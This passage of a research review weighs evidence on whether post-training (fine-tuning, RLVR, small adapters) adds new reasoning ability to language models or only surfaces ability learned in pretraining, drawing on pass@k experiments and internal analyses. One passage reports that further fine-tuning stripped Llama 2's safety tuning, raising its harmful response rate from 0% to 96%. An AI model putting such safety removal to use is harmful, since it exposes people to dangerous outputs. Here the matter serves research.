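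In a summary for lay readers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say their work supports the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". In the paper, they say post-training reduces the complexity of strong performance by several orders of magnitude. These descriptions sound incompatible, but the results support both because they compare different things. Next to the 23.7 terabytes of text in the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, 600 kilobytes is almost nothing. But someone who can supply only a short prompt can't supply 600 kilobytes, and will get a far better result from a model that already contains that information.

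The claim that tuning adds little information also holds only for one task at a time. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, which the paper counts as 180 gigabytes, to cover a very wide range of requests. Some of the information needed for one task will also help with another, but nobody has measured the length of the shortest program that handles all the tasks together.

The fall in length is hard to attribute to post-training alone. The "pretrained" checkpoint comes from the end of the first pretraining stage, so the comparison also spans mid-training. Mid-training used 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B, over three times its post-training data, and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, about 85 times its post-training data. The post-training data of both models also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. A model already trained on a task doesn't need a program to explain it,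 and the researchers concede that this could account for part of the effect. They also ran the comparison on translation and an inference task to separate out the effect of this task-specific training.

### Retraining only the output layer

Another way to quantify "superficial" is to restrict where in the network a change may happen. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, and its output layer, a matrix $W$, turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token, $Wh$. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a base model except $W$ and trained a correction to $W* to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. They call whatever this recovers superficial knowledge, because the correction can restyle the output but can't change how the earlier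 layers relate one token to another.

| Llama 2 model and measure | Base (%) | Base with new output layer (%) | Chat version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K accuracy | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| 13B, GSM8K accuracy | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| 7B, truthful and informative answers | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| 13B, truthful and informative answers | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| 7B, most harmful rating on dangerous requests | 66 | 0 | 0 |
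| 13B, most harmful rating on dangerous requests | 80 | 0 | 0 |

By this test, safety tuning in Llama 2 was entirely superficial. The new output layer recovered an average of 58% of Llama 2's gain in mathematics, but only about 25% for a Mistral model and about 38% for a Qwen model. Safety was also easy to remove. Further fine-tuning raised the 7B chat model's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%, and adding a correction extracted earlier reduced it to 8%, with almost no effect on MMLU.

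One of the mathematics problems shows an error that the new output layer couldn't fix. The problem asks for the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and gave $203. With the new output layer, it laid out the steps and calculated the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330 correctly, but added them up to $894. The chat version gave the correct total of $694. At the total's first digit, it chose 6, while the base model chose 8.

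Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a linear output layer can reach it. When they adapted Olmo 3 7B to GSM8K by training that layer alone, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Their objection is a good reply to the claim that mathematics must need a lot of new knowledge, since a small change earlier in the network might be enough. It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues on where tuning has to act. The doughnut sum suggests that tuning changed a calculation inside the network, even if the change took few bits.

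### Thirteen parameters

Small adapters are the best evidence that a change deep in the network can be tiny. Even the thinnest ordinary LoRA trains about three million numbers in an 8B model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got far below that with an adapter they call TinyLoRA:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$, which many layers can share.

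Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes in total. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes the model store everything in a demonstration, including irrelevant details, while reinforcement learning provides at most one bit of relevant information per attempt, which is whether the attempt was right.

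Much of the 15-point gain on GSM8K may depend on prompts and answer formats, because the same model scored 88.2% in another set-up that Morris and colleagues report, before they trained it at all. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion.

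The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so these 26 bytes can't show what a base model knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* starts from the pretrained model instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between that model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained an adapter on 100 problems to copy a model that had been through reinforcement learning. The adapter had under 0.5% as many parameters as the model and matched it on GSM8K and MATH500.

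How small an adapter can be depends on the pretrained model. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. One would expect both patterns if the adapter mostly selects something the model has already learned. Morris and colleagues caution that all their evidence comes from mathematics.

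### Short programs that are costly to find

Program length leaves out the work of finding the program. To set those 13 numbers, Morris and colleagues had the model attempt 7,500 problems four times each, in three passes, for a total of 90,000 solutions. They repeated this for seven learning rates and three random seeds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the finished program. For IFEval, their training examples came from Olmo 3 32B Think, a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. It wrote ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the correct ones. Similarly, a 20-digit combination for a safe takes only 66 bits to write down but is very hard to guess. Post-training does much of the searching for the user.

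A short program can also produce a skill that was not stored anywhere. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of a game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet running them yields a large network that plays better than any human. Superhuman play is therefore a low-complexity task under the definition of task complexity, even without a pretrained model. The paper concludes that a useful measure of information has to account for limited computing power.

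The second kind of program above may also build something new, because it trains the model as it runs. The prompt programs avoid this problem because they do no training.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure aimed more directly at the difference between surfacing and teaching. It adds up the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

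$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before training on example $i$, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. If the losses on 100 examples, each measured before training on it, total 150 bits, and the final model's losses on 100 new examples would total 50 bits, the model has learned 100 bits that help beyond the training set. Random labels give a value near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

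Donoway and colleagues also explain how a single example can bring out a skill. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already produce all three, and one example shows which is wanted. When the model already has the skill, the information it absorbs per example should fall from the start as the training set grows. When it has to learn something new, that amount may rise at first, because it must learn several pieces before any of them helps much with new problems.

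*Bits That Count* tests these predictions and finds that surfacing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. The most convincing evidence is an intervention Donoway and colleagues describe. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand meant that tuning only had to surface an ability it would otherwise have had to teach, and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. Here, unlike in ordinary pretraining, the researchers knew what the model had learned and when. Their theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples.

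## Whether reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, not from solutions someone else wrote, so it must have produced every solution that training rewards. That makes reinforcement learning look like the clearest case of surfacing what pretraining learned. But the model may have produced some of those solutions only once in hundreds of tries, and it isn't obvious that a solution that rare was "already there" in any useful sense.

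### Rewards from a checker

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) argues that RLHF suits broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but not reasoning, which has to stay consistent over many steps. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model and typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers can run the same program on the base model's attempts to count how often the model solved a problem before reinforcement learning.

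The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r$ stands for the rewards of the whole group. If one of eight attempts is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes the successful response more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore can't reinforce a solution that the model never samples, although training on other problems may make that solution more likely.

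### Success in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256 is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, pass@256 is only 2.5%. The larger $k$ is, the rarer correct answers can be and still be likely to appear among the $k$ samples.

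Evaluators don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ responses to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then average this estimate over all the problems:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct response. If one of four responses is right, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting 1/4 into the simpler formula would give 0.44, and that formula's estimates are too low on average. The version with binomial coefficients is unbiased.

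### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. Their mathematics experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and covered six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME24. For code and for mathematics with images, they started from instruction-tuned models. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and typically 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

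With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative reasoning, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. On AIME24, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Of 51 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

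Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training.

| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Their results include small exceptions. After training with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, the same base model reached 28.0% on pass@1 and 69.7% on pass@256, and the pass@256 score was slightly higher than before training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. The pass@256 gain of about five problems is too small to refute that, but it suggests that the loss can be close to zero.

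A model can reach a right answer through a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues read the successful responses to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the model sometimes got right without reasoning. The base model gave a valid argument for five of six hard problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

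These rates suggest that most of the base model's rare successes were real, but one of the two base-model responses printed as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The problem gives the numbers of residents who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The response gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it adds the four ownership figures, and later gets 805 instead of 905 when it adds 437 and 468, so it still arrives at the correct answer of 73. The other printed response, about placing digits in a grid, is sound.

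Yue and colleagues also used the average loss per token to measure how well the base model predicts the trained model's responses. On the two AIME24 problems they sampled, the base model predicted those responses about as well as its own more likely ones. But an average, like Lin and colleagues' token counts, can hide a few decisive tokens. For example, if the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token response a probability of 1% each, together they add only about 0.05 to the average loss.

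Distillation gave a different result. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions stayed clearly above its base model as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new patterns of reasoning while reinforcement learning can't. The result is good evidence that a teacher can, but it fits less well with the claim about reinforcement learning, because R1 had itself learned to reason at length that way. The patterns that were new to the student could have come from R1's much larger base model or from its reinforcement learning, and this comparison can't separate the two.

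### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@256 can fall even when training teaches a model to solve new problems, because the model may lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training makes such losses likely. A typical run attempts each problem eight times per pass through the data. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise it, but still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

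Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during this training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. The newly solvable problems are weak evidence of new ability, because a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. Some of the "new" solutions were probably ones the base model could already produce, but only rarely.

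An intervention by Chen, Zheng and colleagues gives better evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to shrink the set of problems a model can solve. But the model got no reward for correct solutions. Training could only make its failed responses less likely, which fits the idea that this left more probability for other solutions it already had.

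*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports a higher pass@256 than the base model's, using a curriculum that accounts for which problems are at the edge of the model's ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers treat preserving rare successes, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals. A single pass@256 score combines the results of all three, so a model could discover a fair number of solutions without its score changing.

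### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only makes likely solutions likelier, a different way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. It raises the base model's probability for each whole response $y$ to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results. In the notation of *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026),

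$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha(x)},$$

where $Z_\alpha(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Karan and Du used $\alpha=4$. As an invented example, suppose that one response begins with "a" and has a probability of 0.4, while two others begin with "b" and have 0.3 each. Power sampling raises the first response to 61% and lowers the others to 19% each. Low-temperature sampling, the common way of making a model more predictable, applies the power to one token at a time. It would choose "b" 84% of the time, because the two responses that begin with "b" have a combined probability of 0.6.

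Computing $Z_\alpha(x)$ for real responses is infeasible because there are too many of them. Karan and Du's procedure instead rewrites the response from a random point onwards, then keeps the new or old version with odds that depend on how probable each is, without ever checking an answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, ordinary sampling scored 49.6%, low-temperature sampling 69.0%, power sampling 74.8% and GRPO 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems unlike those in the GRPO training, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety, matching its pass rate at large $k$.

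The procedure generated about 8.8 times as many tokens on MATH500. For problems of this difficulty, the result strongly supports the view that post-training surfaces what pretraining learned, because the procedure had no information about which answers were right. Low-temperature sampling alone closed two-thirds of the gap, so much of GRPO's apparent gain on MATH500 came from correcting for poor sampling of the base model.

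### Borrowing one token in 25

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generates text, one change at a time, to measure how much of the gain each recovered.

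The main intervention is a hybrid of the base model and the trained model. At each position, both models are given the same text so far, and their most likely next tokens are compared. If the tokens match, the base model samples as usual. If they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's most likely token. Other versions force the base model to output particular words, or use its own most likely token where the two models differ.

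| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Begin with "Alright", base model's favourite at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Insert "Wait" by rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Hybrid | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The full version of power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME either. On MATH500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three pairs of models. Karan and Du's figures look far better partly because their baseline was ordinary sampling, whereas Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used a fairly low temperature. The sampler itself may also explain some of the failure on AIME, since the share of responses that reached the 8,192-token limit or otherwise ended without an answer rose from 12% to 22%.

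The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain while taking only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. Its responses averaged over 6,200 tokens, so around 250 tokens in each came from the trained model. The base model continued from each of those tokens, and the responses were nearly twice as long as those it produced alone, so the trained model's tokens affected much more of each response than the 4% they made up.

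All of the hybrid's responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to begin with this word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had. Earlier work traces such cues to the model's training data.

The later tokens are harder to explain as surfacing. With the same opening, taking them from the trained model added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely tokens where the two models disagreed added only 1.5 points, so the benefit came mostly from which tokens the trained model chose, not just from choosing decisively. In a sample of successful responses, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Pauses such as "Wait" were rare, but some came at useful moments. In one response, the trained model's "Wait"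 came just after a computed total of 809 and led to a check for double-counting.

Inserting "Wait" by rule did not reproduce this. One rule added it whenever the base model began a new heading after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Under another rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes the word nearly six times per response. The trained model had evidently learned something about when writing "Wait" helps that these simple rules leave out.

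With more attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@64 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

Supporters of the view that reinforcement learning surfaces existing ability can point to the base and trained models' similar scores at 256 attempts, and to the 96% of the hybrid's tokens that the base model wrote. Opponents can reply that none of the methods that used the base model alone (sharpening, a new opening or a fixed rule) recovered more than about half of the gain. At 256 attempts, the hybrid also beat the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0), which suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 implies. The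 hybrid's lead over the base model is about as large, but that interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model, and their data can't show that it did.

### What changes inside the network

Two studies looked for the change in the models' internal activity. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. They trained one autoencoder on the starting model and all later checkpoints so that each feature kept its meaning throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that grew most during a short training run responded to arithmetic operators, line breaks and the markers around formulas.

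Much of the early gain was in formatting. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when only correct answers in the required format counted, but from 27.5% to 30.8% when correct answers in any format counted. Du and colleagues could produce a similar improvement in the starting model by artificially strengthening the features that had grown. When they trained for another 2,000 steps, however, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting.

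For a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they took 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. This is convincing evidence that training surfaced existing ability on grade-school problems that a model already solves fairly often, but weak evidence about harder ones. They did not report the same check for the model that improved over 2,000 extra steps, so those gains could be new ability or more surfacing.

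Prompting shows a similar difference between easy and hard problems. In Du and colleagues' tests, worked examples raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that a base model can already perform the operations of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to use each. They grouped the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds and, for each kind, found a direction in the base model's internal activity that produces that kind of sentence. They then had the base model write, and wherever the two models disagreed, they used the reasoning model to choose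 which direction to push the base model's activity in.

In four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gap in mathematics scores. In four distilled models, steering recovered 11%. Steering in random directions made performance worse than no steering, so the choice of direction mattered. The difference between the two groups of models agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can add something that reinforcement learning doesn't.

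The "learn when" account goes somewhat further than the evidence. Venhoff and colleagues found the directions by training them to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the directions may contain some of what that model had learned. Recovery on MATH500 was 95% for the smallest model trained with reinforcement learning but only 60% for the largest, so a good deal of the strongest model's gain remains unexplained. The researchers also acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models may only mean that their method failed to find the right directions. The failure of Zhang and colleagues' rules supports the idea that timing matters, but most of the tokens their hybrid borrowed were ordinary words, which are hard to see as decisions about when to check or backtrack.

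### How many attempts should count

Given unlimited attempts, even a model that picks tokens at random would eventually produce every answer, so every answer would count as already present in it. Yue and colleagues concede this, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That answers the objection about random text, but a base model could still reach a correct answer by guessing within that many attempts.

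A checker that picks out one correct response from $k$ supplies up to $\log_2 k$ bits of information about the answer, which is 8 bits at $k=256$ and 10 at $k=1{,}024$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each contains just under 10 bits. Random guessing would solve a given AIME problem 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. On a four-option multiple-choice question, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A high pass@k on such benchmarks is informative only if it is well above the guessing rate or if someone has read the reasoning. Code that must pass many tests is much harder to get right by luck, so Yue and colleagues' coding results deserve more weight than their AIME scores at the largest $k$.

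Smaller budgets avoid most of this problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, asked how many attempts a base model needs to match a given number by its trained version, with at most 16 attempts each. On MATH500, they compared Qwen2.5-7B with its trained version under 24 ways of sampling. The base model never matched the trained one with up to four attempts. It did so under 2 of the 24 methods with eight attempts and under 13 with sixteen. Across models and benchmarks, they could usually predict the trained model's pass@k from the base model's to within about five points, using the rule

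$$N_{\text{base}}\approx\alpha N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta},$$

where $N_{\text{base}}$ and $N_{\text{RL}}$ are the numbers of attempts and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. On AIME, the base model solved too few problems within 16 attempts for the rule to be of much use. Sun and colleagues treat the training recipe and the range of budgets as part of their claim, which is the right way to state it. "The base model matches one trained attempt in about ten of its own" is a finding that further experiments could contradict. "The base model could already do it" isn't, unless someone names a budget.

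The number of attempts made during training also limits how rare a solution can be and still be reinforced. A run with eight attempts per problem over 20 passes makes 160 attempts at each problem, so it would seldom produce a solution that the model finds once in 10,000 tries. If a trained model regularly solved test problems on which its base model succeeded that rarely, the explanation that training only made existing whole solutions more likely would be a poor one. The model would more likely have learned something on other problems and combined it in a new way. A few hundred attempts per problem are enough to rule out most of the easy explanations, but settling cases like this would take many thousands and a test whose answers are hard to guess.

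A model that succeeds within a few hundred attempts is also much less useful than one that succeeds on the first. If a model is right once in 100 tries, using it with a reliable checker only takes more compute, but without a checker the user has to find the right answer among 99 wrong ones. The obvious method is to take the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues report that, over their 120 problems, the most common of the base model's 16 answers was right 16.7% of the time, although at least one of the 16 was right 30% of the time. With a single attempt, the trained model was right more often than the base model's most common answer.

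Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing 20 dependent steps from 12% to 82%. By Harding and Sharadin's standard of reliable success, training that raises a model's success rate from 1% to 90% gives it a capability it lacked, even if the base model would have found every one of its correct solutions in 256 attempts.

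## Evidence that post-training can teach new abilities

If a model solved a problem once in 200 attempts before reinforcement learning and solves it every other time afterwards, it has become more reliable, but it hasn't clearly learned anything new. Evidence of a new ability has to meet a stricter test:

1. Before training, the model finds no complete solution in as many attempts as anyone could feasibly run.
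2. After training, it finds complete solutions.
3. It also solves problems of the same kind that it never trained on.

The last condition rules out memorised answers. The first depends on how many attempts the model gets, because failures can't prove that success is impossible. When a model fails all of $n$ attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about $3/n$ by a standard rule, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. "Absent" therefore means "rarer than about $3/n$". The answers must also be hard to guess.

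### From single functions to nested ones

Ordinary benchmarks make the first condition hard to check, since the pretraining data may have included similar problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, such as one that removes repeated neighbouring letters, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16". They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages.

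The first stage taught the functions one at a time. The model attempted 50,000 problems with each function's code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set of about 116,000 examples. The model then had to apply functions such as func_16 given only their names.

In the second stage, the model saw nested functions without their code. For example, if the inner function removes repeats and the outer one reverses the string, the model should turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "saehit". The researchers trained it on combinations of functions from one group and tested it on combinations from another group, whose functions it had seen only one at a time, in the first stage. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the same problems and then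 learns to imitate its own correct solutions.

| Second-stage training | Two functions (%) | Three functions (%) | Four functions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 | about 15 |

None of these models had trained on chains of three or four functions. On chains of five, a model trained with RL on single functions and pairs beat the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. But on one or two functions, its lead shrank as attempts increased, the pattern Yue and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues suspect that Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities because the base models Yue's team tested could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts.

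The models also failed in different ways. On chains of three, more than half of the first-stage model's responses ignored the nesting altogether. After RL on pairs, none did, and most remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

Some of this carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target (95 + 18 − 14 = 99). A model fine-tuned on the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. None of these models had practised Countdown with RL, so the training on pairs had apparently taught something more general than how to nest these particular functions. A model without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely.

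The five-function result nearly meets the whole test, but only relative to the model after the first stage. Llama 3.1 had presumably seen many nested function calls in pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned it on problems with one function each, which may have trained it to use only one. In a response they print, the first-stage model carefully applies one of two functions and never mentions the other. Reinforcement learning may have partly restored a skill that fine-tuning had suppressed, which would also explain the longer chains. Testing the original model on nested problems, with the code in the prompt, would help show whether reinforcement learning added a new skill or restored an old one.

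The first-stage model could also solve some of the pairs already. During RL, the researchers dropped every problem on which all 16 attempts failed, so the model learned only from pairs it sometimes got right. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that this initial ability matters. Its models had to solve several sub-problems in sequence, using each result in the next. When supervised training had included two-part problems, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without that training, RL brought no improvement, although the models could solve the sub-problems separately.

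*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect in larger models. Training on problems that join two questions raised accuracy on problems that join three from 40% to 69% in a 4B model and from 58% to 78% in a 30B one. Both models already solved too many of the three-question problems before this training for the gains to count as new abilities, but the gains make it less likely that Yuan and colleagues' finding is limited to made-up string functions.

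### When reliable steps are enough

There is a simpler way for reinforcement learning to make unsolvable problems solvable. If a solution needs $M$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain with probability

$$P = p^M.$$

If steps succeed independently, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a ten-step problem 11% of the time. Increasing per-step reliability to 98% raises the success rate to 82%. This is a large practical gain, but it wouldn't count as a new ability, since the weaker model would find a solution within 32 attempts 97% of the time. On a 20-step problem, however, a model with 50% reliability per step succeeds about once in a million attempts, and one with 95% reliability succeeds 36% of the time. Training that only made each step more reliable would in that case produce complete solutions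 that nobody could feasibly have sampled before.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that much of what looks like new reasoning comes from performing individual steps more reliably. They built four artificial algebraic systems, such as a simplified cipher machine in which A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with RL on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. After training, 22.6% of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96 across problems.

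The jump to 60% is too large to be sampling noise, but 128 attempts may be too few to show that the models couldn't solve the problems before training. In Wang and colleagues' own illustration, training raises the reliability of each of five steps from 30% to 70%, which raises overall success from 0.24% to 17%. The untrained model would probably fail 128 times in a row, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the problems may also have become solvable because the models learned how to present an answer. The checker accepted only an exact match in the required format, and rewards started near zero even on single operations.

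More reliable individual steps can't explain the string results. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, so the formula predicts 73% on chains of three, but the model scored close to zero. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same problem in mathematics. After RL, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but almost always failed when a solution needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Wang and colleagues' expressions spelled out every operation, so the models mostly had to carry each one out correctly. Performing each part reliably isn't enough when a model also has to work out how the parts fit together.

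### A study that controlled all three stages

All of these experiments began with models whose pretraining was largely unknown. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) instead pretrained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. The same network can be written as a story about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. The researchers removed duplicates across training and test sets, and they counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which practically rules out lucky guesses.

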